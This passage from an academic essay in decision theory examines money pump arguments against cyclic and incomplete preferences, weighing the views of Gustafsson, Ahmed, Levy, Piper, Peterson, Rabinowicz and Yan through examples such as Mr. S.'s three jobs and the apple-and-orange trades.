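Ahmed defends cyclic preferences in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2017). In the abstract, he suggests that many people probably have such preferences and proposes an approach to sequential choice that would make them immune to the newer money pumps. Under this approach, called self-regulation, the agent considers which results it would choose if it could pick directly from the results of all its available plans. It must then avoid, if it can, any option that could rationally lead to a result it would not have picked.

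In the Upfront Money Pump, the possible results are A, A−, B and C. The agent would not choose A− from this list, at least on the rule Gustafsson uses for choosing from a cycle. So self-regulation forbids it to pay at node 1, which means it has to refuse the first offer. After that it can't lose any money, because none of the results it can still reach involves a payment.

Yet the agent prefers A− to B, so if it expects to take B at node 2, refusing means giving up A− for something it likes less. Gustafsson's main objection is that the proof by contradiction also applies to self-regulating agents, so refusing is still irrational for them. He discusses two responses from Ahmed. The first is that these agents avoid exploitation even if they are irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant because he wants to know whether rationality rules out cyclic preferences. That's fair, but the response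 matters a great deal to whether agents with cyclic preferences will in fact lose money.

Ahmed's second response is a principle for choosing at each node. The agent should hold fixed what it would choose later and take an option whose result it would choose from among the results of all available plans. Gustafsson thinks this assumes what Ahmed needs to show, since it is basically self-regulation. He adds that the principle is compatible with backward induction for agents whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory. If so, we can't learn from those agents' choices which approach is right for agents with cyclic preferences.

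Gustafsson also constructs a pump that is meant to work against self-regulation. Gustafsson's Self-Regulation Money Pump starts with a gamble, which we can think of as a ticket with an equal chance of winning A, B or C. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep the ticket for a small fee, with no more offers to follow. If the agent refuses, the draw takes place, and he makes one last offer:

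- If the agent has won A, he offers C for two fees.
- If it has won B, he offers A for two fees.
- If it has won C, he offers B for two fees.

The agent's preferences are strong enough to survive two fees, so it would accept any of these trades. Refusing at the start gives it an equal chance of A, B or C, minus two fees. Paying at the start gives it the same chances minus only one fee, which it prefers. If it chose directly among all its plans, it would take neither, because it prefers the free ticket to both. But self-regulation forbids such options only when the agent can avoid them, and at the start it has no others. So it seems the agent should pay the fee, although it could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

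This pump needs one assumption that the Upfront Money Pump doesn't, which is that the agent prefers one gamble to another if both offer the same prizes with the same chances but the second charges more for each prize. That is hard to deny, even for someone who dislikes risk. To escape, a self-regulating agent would need a stricter rule that made it refuse C after winning A, even though no more offers would follow and it would rather have C and pay two fees than have A.

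## Cyclic preferences and the missing choice-worthy option

The disputes about foresight and self-trust arise because the exploiter's offers come one after another. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that these disputes are irrelevant, because a simpler argument against cyclic preferences needs only one choice. As Levy explains, Mr. S. faces no series of trades in this version, so he has no later offers to foresee and no plan to stick to.

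### One choice among three jobs

Suppose Mr. S. holds the full professorship (A), and the department head offers him one free swap for either the associate post (B) or the assistant post (C). He prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever post he chooses, he would rather have another. He can decline the swap, but that leaves him with A, which is part of the cycle.

The argument has four premises:

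1. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. It faces a single choice among A, B and C, and has to end up with exactly one of them.
3. Its preferences between pairs still hold when all three options are available.
4. It is irrational to choose an option if one prefers another available option.

So whichever job Mr. S. ends up with, he has chosen irrationally. In the passage that Piper quotes, Gustafsson calls premise 4 the non-dominated choice principle. To conclude that the preferences are irrational, rather than the choice, we also need something like the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, according to which one such case is enough to make preferences irrational. Someone who prefers A to B and both to C would keep A, so the problem isn't the set of options.

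Gustafsson finds this kind of argument in Tullock (1964). Economists often put it in terms of indecision. In the standard version, as Rubinstein and Segal describe it in *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons* (2011), someone with cyclic preferences freezes in front of three options because he finds a better alternative to each, and this may then push him to revise his preferences. This is a prediction about behaviour, whereas Gustafsson's conclusion is about rationality. Freezing wouldn't help Mr. S. anyway, because if he hesitates until the offer lapses, he has kept A.

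Rubinstein and Segal think the indecision argument has much less force against people who compare options by a random procedure. Suppose someone compares two lotteries by sampling each once and preferring the one with the higher result. Lottery A pays 4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1, B pays 3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0, and C always pays 2. If she takes fresh samples for each of the three comparisons, she gets a cycle with probability 8/27, or about 30%. They prove that no three lotteries can produce cycles more often, as long as each has finitely many prizes and no two share a prize. So she will usually get a clear ranking, and if she doesn't, she can sample again. This is less reassuring for long menus, because a cycle becomes almost certain with enough similar lotteries. Resampling also doesn't help Mr. S., whose preferences are fixed.

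### What the forced choice adds

Premise 2 contains a stipulation that Gustafsson introduced to answer an objection based on Arrow's work. Arrow restricted preference to choices between pairs, so one might object that we can't infer anything from Mr. S.'s preferences about what he would do if offered three jobs. In a passage that Levy quotes, Gustafsson replies that we only need to know that Mr. S. would choose something, not which job he would choose, and "we can just stipulate" that he has to choose.

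We can test what this stipulation does by adding a fourth option, N, which is to take none of the three. If Mr. S. holds A and can only keep it or swap it, N is not available, because refusing every swap means choosing A. But N becomes a separate option if he can also resign, or if he starts with no job.

If he would rather have any of the jobs than none, N is no more choice-worthy than the others, and the argument works as before. It works even if he prefers only one of the jobs to N. For example, if he would rather be unemployed than take A or B, but prefers C to unemployment, then for every option on the menu there is still another he prefers.

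Suppose he prefers none of the three jobs to unemployment (N). He may prefer unemployment to all three, or have a preferential gap between unemployment and each job. Either way, he can decline all three without violating premise 4, so the argument fails for this menu.

This escape doesn't save his preferences, because the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability requires only one possible menu on which he must go wrong. When Mr. S. holds A, such a menu can include walking away, since he would then keep A, which he likes less than C. The argument therefore doesn't depend on someone having removed that option, which would be suspicious. The word "forced" makes the stipulation sound more demanding than it is, because it takes an option away only from an agent that starts with nothing. Even then, an agent that prefers N to A, A to B, and B to C would be worse off without N but would still have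 A as a choice-worthy option.

I think premise 4 is a bigger problem than the stipulation.

Someone who can receive any whole number of dollars she names would always rather have named a higher number. Premise 4 and the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability together imply that her preference for more money is irrational. The obvious fix is to restrict premise 4 to finite menus, but the argument would still apply to Mr. S.

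But if only exploitation counts as a sign of irrationality, as Gustafsson holds in his 2022 book, this single choice can't show that Mr. S. is irrational. He loses nothing by keeping A, and if he swaps it for C, he gets something he likes better. In a footnote, Gustafsson says only that regretting any choice from the three "may be a sign of irrationality in itself".

### Does a third option change the comparison?

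Levy objects to premise 3. Forcing Mr. S. to choose guarantees that he will take a job, but it doesn't show what he prefers when all three are available. If his preferences between pairs don't determine this, he may be able to choose a job without preferring another to it. For example, he could pick at random or consider all three jobs together.

Levy's main example is Broome's character Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, rather go mountaineering than stay at home, and rather stay at home than visit Rome. This is because staying at home seems cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, while choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured. These preferences look cyclic, but Maurice may happily go to Rome when all three options are available.

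According to Levy, the single-choice argument relies on the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, or at least on a weaker condition called Property α. Under Property α, someone who chooses an option from a menu must also choose it from any smaller menu that includes it. Maurice violates this, because he picks Rome from the three but stays at home when Rome is the only alternative. Anyone who chooses in line with a cycle of this kind must violate it, since each of the three options loses one of the pairwise choices. Levy takes Maurice to show that such conditions are implausible as an account of preference.

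One reply is that Maurice never had cyclic preferences. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, because only the second makes him look like a coward. Once we separate the two, his preferences form a ranking: home instead of Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, and last, home instead of mountaineering.

Levy accepts that this may clear Maurice but points out, following Broome, that we can't redescribe every cycle this way. If we could, the requirement to avoid cycles would be empty, because nobody could violate it. So there must be cases in which the agent has to treat "C rather than A" and "C rather than B" as equivalent. Even then, Levy argues, the agent could regard "C rather than A or B" differently. The agent could then choose A from the three options without preferring C to A.

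If it makes no difference to C whether the agent turned down A or B, it is hard to see why it would make a difference that the agent turned down both. Under Gustafsson's Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. So if the larger menu changes something the agent may rationally care about, C is a different option. Otherwise, the preference for C over A should carry over.

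He applies the principle to a more awkward version of Maurice, who also prefers mountaineering to the option of staying at home with Rome as the only alternative. This preference completes a real cycle, but nobody could ever offer Maurice that choice, because mountaineering would then be an alternative too. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may rationally care about cowardice, but not about which trip he turned down. The relevant option is therefore staying at home without being a coward. Someone could offer him a choice between that and mountaineering, perhaps just after he had come back from a dangerous climb.

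The coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar is a problem for the principle. If rationality required indifference between cups that taste the same, one lump would be the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one would not be the same as three. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because a cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three, while a cup with two doesn't.

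Levy also says that the single-choice argument depends on rare circumstances, because preferences so often vary with the menu. But under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability one possible case is enough, and rarity would matter only if the argument were meant to warn of likely losses. Levy concludes that an agent with cyclic preferences can make a satisfactory choice from the three options and still be irrational, so the argument hasn't identified what makes the agent irrational.

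### Can a single choice reveal a cycle?

In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper argues that Gustafsson hasn't removed time from the argument. If Mr. S. chooses only once among the three jobs, he most prefers the job he chooses, because nothing else in the situation fixes his preferences. If he instead ranks all three at once, any ranking he gives is orderly. He can choose one job while preferring another only if he formed his preferences earlier, on more than one occasion. Piper concludes that cycles require a series of comparisons over time, and that Schick's and McClennen's proposals about learning from the past and planning ahead are still relevant.

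Piper notes that this reasoning assumes the theory of revealed preference, on which an agent's choices reveal its preferences. She attributes the theory to Davidson and colleagues, and says in a footnote that there is good reason to reject it. One can instead treat a preference as a lasting disposition and a choice as only evidence of it. On that view, Mr. S. can have all three preferences at once even though he can't display them all at once, just as a sugar cube is both soluble and flammable before anyone wets or burns it.

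Piper is right that no single choice could show an observer that Mr. S. has cyclic preferences. Mr. S. also probably made his three comparisons at different times. But neither point resolves the choice he now faces. Schick advised noticing the pattern and refusing further trades, and here refusing leaves him with A, even though he prefers C to A. If he revises his preferences instead, he gives up the cycle without showing that it was rational.

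### Begging the question, and rational dilemmas

One can also accuse the single-choice argument of begging the question. Anyone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational knows that an agent with a cycle will prefer another of the three options to whichever it chooses. They must therefore think that such a choice can be rational. Premise 4 denies this, and the argument gives them no reason to accept that premise.

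The usual money pump does better here, because its main premise is that it's irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free. A defender of cyclic preferences can accept that premise without giving up the cycle, since even an agent with cyclic preferences ranks A− below A. Removing the trades avoids the objections about refusing offers, but it replaces this premise with one that the defender has every reason to reject.

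Even someone who accepts premise 4 might say that Mr. S. faces a rational dilemma, in which every option is impermissible although he has done nothing irrational to get there. A midwife could face a similar dilemma if she promises in good faith to attend two births due a month apart, and both women go into labour on the same night. She will break a promise whatever she does, but we don't conclude that she was wrong to make either one. Likewise, Mr. S.'s preferences may not be irrational, even though they leave him with no permissible option.

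The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability rules this out for preferences, so anyone who accepts such dilemmas will reject the principle and the money pumps that rely on it. But the comparison with the midwife is weak. Her dilemma comes from a coincidence that would trap anyone who had made the same promises, and any promises she could sensibly make would be vulnerable to some coincidence. Mr. S. faces his dilemma because of his own preferences, and he could avoid it on every finite menu by having orderly ones. The comparison works better for the person who may name any number of dollars, because the menu itself has no best option.

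### Two rules for choosing from a cycle

A defender of cyclic preferences who rejects premise 4 needs another account of which choices are permissible. Gustafsson compares two rules:

- The Maximization Rule permits choosing X if and only if there is no feasible option Y such that Y ≻ X.
- The Uncovered-Choice Rule permits choosing X if and only if there is no feasible option Y such that Y ≻ X and, for every feasible Z, Y ≻ Z if X ≻ Z.

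One option beats another if the agent prefers the first to the second. The Maximization Rule excludes any option that another option beats. The Uncovered-Choice Rule, which Gustafsson takes from Schwartz, excludes X only if some option beats both X and everything that X beats. The table applies both rules to a menu that includes A−, assuming that the agent prefers C to A−.

| Option | What it beats | What beats it | Maximization Rule | Uncovered-Choice Rule |
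|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A−, B | C | Not permitted | Permitted |
| A− | B | A, C | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| B | C | A, A− | Not permitted | Permitted |
| C | A, A− | B | Not permitted | Permitted |

The Maximization Rule permits nothing on this menu. The Uncovered-Choice Rule permits A because C, the only option that beats A, doesn't beat B, and A does. It excludes A− because A beats both A− and B, the only option that A− beats. So the agent may take any of the three jobs, but it may not pay for A when it can have A for free.

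If the Uncovered-Choice Rule is correct, premise 4 is false and the single-choice argument fails. We can't settle whether it is correct by looking at agents whose strict preferences are transitive, because the two rules agree for them. If Y beats X for such an agent, Y also beats everything that X beats, so both rules exclude X. The Uncovered-Choice Rule always permits at least one option on a finite menu, but it permits nothing when someone may name any number of dollars, since for any number they name, a higher one beats it and everything below it.

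A rule can also be too permissive. Schwartz's earlier Generalized Optimal-Choice Rule permits every option in the smallest groups whose members are not beaten by any option outside the group. Here, A, B and C don't form such a group, because A− beats B. The group must also include A−, so the rule permits the agent to pay for A even though A is available for free on the same menu.

Economists have also considered weaker standards. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) note that requiring a chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative may be too demanding, and that we may not want to call everyone who falls short irrational. They discuss non-deteriorating choice, which requires only that the agent not end up with something worse than a reference option. If the reference option is the agent's holding, Mr. S. may keep A or swap it for C, but he may not take B. This gives him permissible choices,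 but it wouldn't protect him from the Standard Money Pump if the reference option changed with each trade. He prefers C to A, B to C, and A− to B, so no single trade leaves him with something worse than what he gave up.

### The Three-Way Money Pump

The Three-Way Money Pump, which Gustafsson takes from Cantwell, starts with a choice among three branches. The agent's preferences have to be strong enough to survive a small fee, so that A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ B− ≻ C ≻ C− ≻ A. Each branch ends in a choice between two results:

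| Branch | Final choice | What the agent takes | Where it was free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− or B | A− | A on branch 3 |
| 2 | B− or C | B− | B on branch 1 |
| 3 | C− or A | C− | C on branch 2 |

An agent that foresees its final choices is in effect choosing among A−, B− and C− at the start. It presumably prefers A− to B−, B− to C−, and C− to A−, so it is in the same position as Mr. S. with his three jobs. The Maximization Rule permits none of the branches, while the Uncovered-Choice Rule permits all of them. Self-regulation doesn't help either, because the agent has to take one of the branches, and each leads to a result it would not have picked from the full list.

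But because the agent might take any branch, the exploiter can't predict what he will have to give up. If the agent starts with A, the exploiter collects a fee on branch 1 without giving up anything. On branch 2, he gives up B in exchange for A and the fee. This leaves the agent worse off by its own standards, though it hasn't paid for something it already had. On branch 3, he gives up C, and the agent is better off.

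Gustafsson rejects the scheme partly because it looks less profitable for the exploiter, but that depends on who the exploiter is. A department head who doesn't care which rank Mr. S. gets would collect a fee on every branch. Even so, Mr. S. would pay for something he could have kept only on branch 1, and nothing requires him to take that branch.

The Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem by offering the agent only two options at a time. With two options, the Maximization Rule and the Uncovered-Choice Rule both permit only the one the agent prefers. An exploiter who knows that the agent reasons backwards can therefore predict each choice without knowing how someone with cyclic preferences should choose among three options. The series of offers thus has a purpose that Gustafsson overlooked in his 2013 argument, since the series can count against cyclic preferences even if Mr. S. may rationally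 take any of the three jobs.

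## Incomplete preferences and merely permitted exploitation

The exploiter can no longer predict every choice when the agent has a preferential gap. If a woman can't rank an apple against an orange, and a ten-cent charge for one of them still doesn't give her a preference, the exploiter can't tell from her preferences which fruit she will take.

### An apple, an orange and ten cents

Gustafsson calls the earlier example, in which she can swap her apple for the orange and then pay ten cents to swap back, the Single-Souring Money Pump, and traces it to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The woman knows about both offers in advance. If A is the apple, B the orange and A− the apple minus ten cents, the woman's preferences are A ≻ A−, A ∥ B and A− ∥ B. She can do three things:

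| What she does | What she ends with | Compared with keeping the apple |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the orange | A | The same |
| Takes the orange and keeps it | B | Neither is preferred |
| Takes the orange, then pays to get the apple back | A− | Worse |

Only the last of these is exploitation, and nothing in her preferences requires it.

The exploiter therefore takes a risk. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at each offer. Half the time she refuses the orange and nothing happens. A quarter of the time he gets ten cents, and a quarter of the time he is left with her apple instead of his orange. On average he gains only if he values the orange at less than ten cents more than the apple. A greengrocer with crates of both might find this worthwhile. But a preference gap doesn't imply that she chooses at random. She might just as easily have a habit of keeping whatever she holds, in which case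 he would never get anything.

### Why indifference is safe

If she were indifferent between the apple and the orange, the scheme would fail, because she would rather keep the fruit she had than pay to swap it. She could swap one fruit for the other repeatedly for free without losing anything.

More generally, no agent with complete and transitive preferences could rationally make both trades. She would pay the ten cents only if she liked A− at least as much as the orange. Since she likes the apple without the charge more than A−, she would also like it more than the orange and wouldn't have given it up.

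She can be exploited because the gap in her preferences survives small costs, not merely because she can't rank the fruit. Gustafsson points out that if we took preferences that satisfy expected utility theory and replaced every indifference with a gap that any souring would break, the agent would be no easier to exploit. It is enough for the gap to survive a small cost attached to one of the fruits. If she preferred the orange to the apple minus ten cents, but couldn't rank the apple against the orange minus ten cents, the exploiter could find someone with the same preferences who holds the orange and run the scheme in reverse.

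John Broome proposed a stricter test for telling equal value from incomparability. Two things are equally good only if anything better than one is also better than the other, and likewise for worse. The apple and the orange fail this test if the ten-cent apple is worse than the apple but not worse than the orange. Gustafsson avoids a version of the test for preferences because it would make indifference transitive by definition, and he wants to argue for transitivity.

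### Four claims that cannot all be true

Suppose the woman makes both trades. Each of these claims about her is plausible:

- Neither trade was irrational, because each time she had no preference between the two fruits on offer.
- Making both trades was irrational, because she knowingly paid for an apple she could have kept.
- Her preferences and beliefs are not irrational.
- If an agent whose preferences and beliefs are not irrational makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational.

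Gustafsson calls the last claim the Principle of Rational Decomposition. He argues that people make choices one at a time, so a rule against the sequence can't keep her from paying if none of her individual choices is irrational. If the rule did make it irrational for her to pay at the last step, the sequence would contain an irrational choice, and the principle would hold.

Two acts can be fine separately but wrong together. Suppose a cook is going to add neither salt nor soy sauce to a soup, which will leave it bland. Adding either one would improve the soup, but adding both would ruin it. Gustafsson replies that examples like this involve a single choice. If the cook instead adds the salt first and then considers the soy sauce, adding the soy sauce is plainly wrong, so the sequence contains a bad choice.

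Someone who accepts the principle, and who thinks the sequence was irrational though neither trade was, must blame the woman's preferences. That would be a quick argument against preferential gaps, but it depends on whether she was free to make both trades. The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability doesn't support the argument, because it condemns only preferences that force an agent to violate a requirement, and she could have kept the apple or the orange.

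### Parity, clumps and surprise

Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, assumed that such an agent is free to make either choice. He was arguing against a family of views about value. Chang holds that two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Others speak of rough equality. Nien-he Hsieh suggested that some values are "clumpy", meaning that things fall into groups, roughly as essays fall into letter grades, with no precise ranking within a group.

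Peterson's central premise is that value guides choice. One may not choose the less valuable of two things, but one may choose either if they are equally valuable, on a par, or in the same clump. He argued that an agent who accepts this and a few other plausible premises can be exploited in a money pump. If the apple is on a par with the orange, and the orange with the ten-cent apple, each of the woman's trades is permitted.

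Steglich-Petersen (2012), in *Clumps and Pumps*, replied that the argument fails against clumpiness. The reply doesn't extend to Peterson's separate arguments against parity and rough equality. Clumps can be treated differently because Peterson assumed that nothing belongs to more than one of them, remarking that a pump would otherwise be trivial to construct. So if the apple shares a clump with the orange, and the orange shares one with the ten-cent apple, all three are in the same clump, and in terms of clumps the woman has lost nothing by paying. A pump against clumpiness therefore needs some other sense in which the free apple is better, and an agent who recognises that difference could also use it when choosing.

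The exchange also depended on what the agent knows. In the version Steglich-Petersen discusses, she does not expect either offer, because it might be irrational to start a series of trades that she knows will leave her worse off. This protects the claim that the first trade is permitted, but it also weakens the charge against her. If she swaps an apple for an orange without knowing that a second offer will follow, she has not knowingly paid for anything she could have kept. Gustafsson notes that Peterson's case for permitting the first trade also assumes that the agent considers one offer at a time. If she knows about both offers in advance, it is no longer obvious that she may take the orange.

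### Blaming the first trade

Gustafsson thinks taking the orange is the irrational choice. When the woman pays the ten cents, the free apple is already gone, and she is choosing between two things she can't rank. Under Decision-Tree Separability, what she could have had earlier is irrelevant. Some rules would make her refuse at this point, but they require her to consider what she has already given up. She should regret the earlier trade, since that was when she gave up the free apple, which she prefers to what she ended up with.

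This explains what went wrong if she pays, but leaves open whether her first trade is irrational if she keeps the orange. Gustafsson argued in 2016 that the trade is irrational only if she goes on to pay. On that view, whether she acts rationally at noon can depend on what she does at one o'clock. He has since rejected this. Under what he calls the Principle of Future-Choice Independence, the rationality of a choice may depend on what the agent predicts, but not on what she will in fact do later. So if taking the orange is irrational when she later pays, it is also irrational when she keeps it.

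She should therefore keep the apple, and an agent who keeps it can't be exploited in this way. So on Gustafsson's own account, the Single-Souring Money Pump doesn't show that preferential gaps are irrational. He needs a longer series of offers, the Precaution Money Pump, in which the same kind of caution leads the agent to pay.

On Gustafsson's solution, a woman who will receive only the first offer may swap her apple for the orange. If she knows that the ten-cent offer will follow, she may not swap, even if she is certain that she would turn that offer down. It is strange that an offer she is sure to refuse should make a harmless swap irrational, but Gustafsson accepts this because his argument makes no assumptions about how confident she is.

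### A choice with no safe first step

Blaming the first trade works only if there is a safe alternative to it. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* (Yan 2022) starts with a case, based on an example of Chang's, in which there isn't one. Someone finds that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of tea, and slightly improving the tea would not change this. She chooses one, and may then keep it or swap it for a slightly worse version of the other. If she chooses the coffee and then swaps it for the worse tea, she ends up with a worse drink than if she had chosen the original tea and kept it. The same can happen if she starts with the tea.

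This case has the same structure as Gustafsson's Dual-Souring Money Pump. Whichever drink she chooses first, she could end up with a worse version of the other without choosing against any preference. If that possibility made it irrational to choose one drink first, it would make it irrational to choose the other first too. But on Gustafsson's definitions the two options can't both be irrational, because an option is irrational only if rationality permits the alternative. So if switching is irrational, either her second choice or her preferences must be at fault.

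Gustafsson declines to draw this conclusion, because here too the exploiter may only end up swapping one thing for another. The principle about two-step choices that he takes from Broome, under which the man who bought the parking permit for $5 chose irrationally, doesn't apply either. It covers cases in which the agent could have taken the better version at the first step with no further choice to make, but the drinker who wants the coffee has to choose it and then refuse another offer. It is hard to see why having to refuse one more offer should decide whether a sequence of choices is irrational, unless only exploitation counts.

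### An irrational sequence of rational choices

One could instead reject the Principle of Rational Decomposition. Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value Relations Revisited*, has an example that Gustafsson treats as an attempt to do this. It represents an agent with a gap as undecided between complete rankings. Applied to the fruit, suppose the woman is undecided between two:

- Orange first: B ≻ A ≻ A−.
- Apple first: A ≻ A− ≻ B.

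The orange-first ranking supports giving up the apple for the orange, and the apple-first ranking supports paying to get the apple back. But neither ranking supports doing both, because each places A above A−. So the woman's choices are irrational together, although each choice has the support of at least one of her rankings. This diagnosis is appealing because her mistake seems to be acting on one ranking at noon and the other at one o'clock.

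The example again assumes that she considers one trade at a time. If she expected to pay for the apple at the second step, both rankings would count against taking the orange. In correspondence with Gustafsson, Rabinowicz has suggested that she could instead be mistakenly confident that she will keep the orange. Gustafsson replies that the ban on the sequence still gives her no guidance at any moment. If she had to check at the last step whether a single ranking supports everything she has done, that would guide her, but it would also make paying irrational, so the example would no longer be a counterexample.

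Yan develops the difficulty by asking what the woman should do once she holds the orange. Judged alone, paying is no worse than refusing. Judged as the end of a sequence, it is worse. There are three possibilities:

1. There is no overall verdict. The woman is left with two conflicting assessments, and in fact with very many, since each choice completes countless sequences, including the sequence of every choice she has ever made.
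2. The overall verdict always follows the assessment of the single choice. The assessment of the sequence then never makes any difference to what she should do.
3. The overall verdict sometimes follows the assessment of the sequence. What she should do then depends on options that are no longer available.

Someone who thinks sequences of choices can be irrational could accept the second possibility and say that the assessment still helps us judge people afterwards. We can call a week of small purchases foolish without calling any one of them foolish. But this is a modest kind of irrationality, and it would be odd to condemn someone's preferences because of it.

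### Can it be rational to pump oneself?

Yan concludes that the sequence isn't irrational in the first place, or at least that it is no less rational than the alternatives. The argument for this starts from three principles:

- **Comparative Money Pump Principle:** where there is no risk, it is less rational to make choices that one knows will lead to a worse result than another available sequence than to make choices of which one doesn't know this.
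- **Sequence-Constituent Principle:** one sequence is more rational than another only if some of their individual choices differ in rationality in a way that favours it.
- **Rationality-Availability Principle:** where only the value of the options matters, one option is more rational than another only if a comparison between the options now available favours it.

Yan uses two situations, restated here with fruit, to prove that these conflict. In one, the woman first chooses between an orange and an apple that comes with ten cents. If she takes the orange, she may then keep it or swap it for a plain apple. Swapping would leave her with the apple but without the ten cents, so keeping the orange is more rational. In the other, she first chooses between an apple and an orange that comes with ten cents. If she takes the apple, she may then keep it or swap it for a plain orange, and now keeping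 the apple is more rational.

In each situation, the two sequences we are comparing begin with the same choice, so the difference between them must come from the last choice. Both times, that choice is between a plain apple and a plain orange. A comparison between those two fruits can't favour the orange in one situation and the apple in the other.

Gustafsson's solution doesn't avoid this conflict. On his view, the woman who takes the orange and keeps it makes the same irrational first trade as the woman who takes the orange and then pays, and neither makes an irrational second choice. So he must deny either that paying makes the second woman less rational or that a difference in rationality between sequences has to come from their individual choices. His Principle of Rational Decomposition is weaker than Yan's principle about sequences and allows him to deny either.

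Yan defends the third principle by comparing its rejection to the sunk cost fallacy. If Hillary has paid for half a canal, the money she has spent is no reason to finish it. She may use that spending as a tie-breaker if finishing and stopping are equally good, but she doesn't have to. Similarly, someone with an orange may refuse the ten-cent apple because she once had the apple for free. But self-pumping would be ruled out only if rationality required her to refuse.

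The remaining option is to give up the Comparative Money Pump Principle. This is easiest to accept if a gap is just ignorance of which option is better, and if what a person should do depends on the facts rather than on what she knows. Suppose the apple is better than the orange by more than ten cents. A woman who has mistakenly given up the apple is right to pay ten cents to get it back, even though she ends up ten cents poorer than when she started.

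Yan's main argument, which doesn't depend on that view of gaps, compares an agent at two times with two players in a game, as Hedden did in defending cyclic preferences. Gustafsson objected to Hedden that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma want different things, but the players in Yan's game share all their preferences. They are two parents choosing a drink for their child, and neither can rank tea against hot chocolate. One parent picks a drink, and the other decides whether to keep it or swap it for a slightly worse version of the drink the first parent turned down. Whatever one parent does, the other can't get a result that both would prefer. So neither parent chooses irrationally, even if the child ends up with the worse hot chocolate when the better one was available. Yan argues that one person who makes both choices doesn't choose irrationally either.

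One reply is that sensible parents would agree beforehand to keep whatever they chose first. A single person could likewise commit herself to the tea, and Chang's work on hard choices treats commitment as important. But if committing herself makes her prefer the tea, it closes the gap in her preferences, and her refusal to switch needs no special explanation. Yan rules this out by stipulating that her preferences stay incomplete throughout.

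A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't carry over to the Single-Souring Money Pump. Suppose the child already has the apple, one parent decides whether to swap it for the orange, and the other decides whether to pay ten cents to swap it back. If the second parent is going to pay, the first can do better by refusing the swap, because the child then keeps the apple and the family keeps its ten cents. In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own choice. The two trades are an equilibrium in the drinks case but not here, because here the first parent can end the matter by refusing. This supports Gustafsson's view that the mistake is giving up the apple.

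Yan also compares the woman who pays with a twin who has the same preferences but doesn't pay. If the twin also took the orange, both faced the same last choice, between fruits that neither could rank, and the twin had no better reason for keeping the orange than the woman had for paying. Yan admits that the woman can still seem less rational because nobody forced her to pay. An agent with cyclic preferences in the Upfront Money Pump can at least say that refusing would have gone against its preferences, but the woman can't.

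## From permission to requirement: the precaution argument against incomplete preferences

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, an agent with a preferential gap can pay for what it already had, but it can also avoid paying without going against any preference. To show that the gap itself is irrational, Gustafsson needs a case in which rationality requires the agent to pay. He argues that a rational agent avoids later choices in which it might lose something and can't gain anything. He then describes a series of offers in which the agent can avoid such a choice only by paying at the start.

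### The rule and its derivation

Gustafsson calls the rule Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. It forbids giving up X to face a later choice where you could end up with a souring of X without being irrational, and could not end up with anything you prefer to X.

The woman with the apple can't rank it against an orange. If she swaps it for the orange, she will get one more offer, to trade the orange and ten cents for the apple. Swapping could therefore leave her with the apple minus ten cents, which is worse than the apple, or with the orange, which she doesn't prefer to the apple. So the rule requires her to keep the apple.

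The exact version covers an agent that knows which offers are coming and can either take X now or go on to a choice between X− and Y. The agent must take X if it prefers X to X− and does not prefer Y to X−. (If its preferences are transitive, it then can't prefer Y to X either.)

Gustafsson derives the rule from four familiar principles: Decision-Tree Separability, the Irrationality of Single Sourings, the Principle of Rational Decomposition and the Principle of Future-Choice Independence. The last principle covers the agent's preferences and beliefs as well as its choices, so what the agent will in fact choose later can't affect whether its present preferences, beliefs or choices are rational.

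The derivation is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose the woman takes the orange, knowing that the ten-cent offer will follow, and that her preferences, her beliefs and this choice are all free of irrationality.
2. Consider what would be true if she then paid. Her preferences and beliefs up to that point would be just what they are now, and by Future-Choice Independence her later payment couldn't make them irrational.
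3. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, taking the orange and then paying would be an irrational sequence of choices.
4. By Rational Decomposition, at least one of the two choices would be irrational.
5. By Decision-Tree Separability, it wouldn't be the payment. The free apple is out of reach by then, and she doesn't prefer the orange to the ten-cent apple.
6. So it would be the first trade. By Future-Choice Independence, that trade is irrational whether or not she goes on to pay, which contradicts the first step.

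Without Decision-Tree Separability, step 5 fails, because we could say that the woman must not pay at one o'clock, having turned down the free apple at noon. Forward induction, in which an agent assumes that its past choices were rational, would give this result. If taking the orange was rational, it can't have been a step towards buying back her own apple, so she has to keep the orange. Gustafsson replies that players in a game reason like this about one another because past moves help predict future ones. The woman is making her last choice and has nothing left to predict, so the free apple is a sunk cost.

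A common complaint about this step is the title of a forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*. In a separate forum exchange, Gustafsson replies that his argument doesn't depend on agents having poor memories. The woman can remember the free apple, but he thinks this gives her no reason to rule out the ten-cent one.

One can also challenge Step 6 by running it in the opposite direction. Future-Choice Independence requires the same verdict on the noon trade whether or not the woman pays later, but leaves open which verdict. Gustafsson starts from the case where she pays, finds fault with her first trade, and extends that verdict to the case where she keeps the orange. But someone who swaps an apple for an orange and eats the orange seems to have done nothing wrong. If we start from that case instead, the first trade is fine in both cases, and we have to reject one of the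 other three principles.

### Two branches and no safe choice

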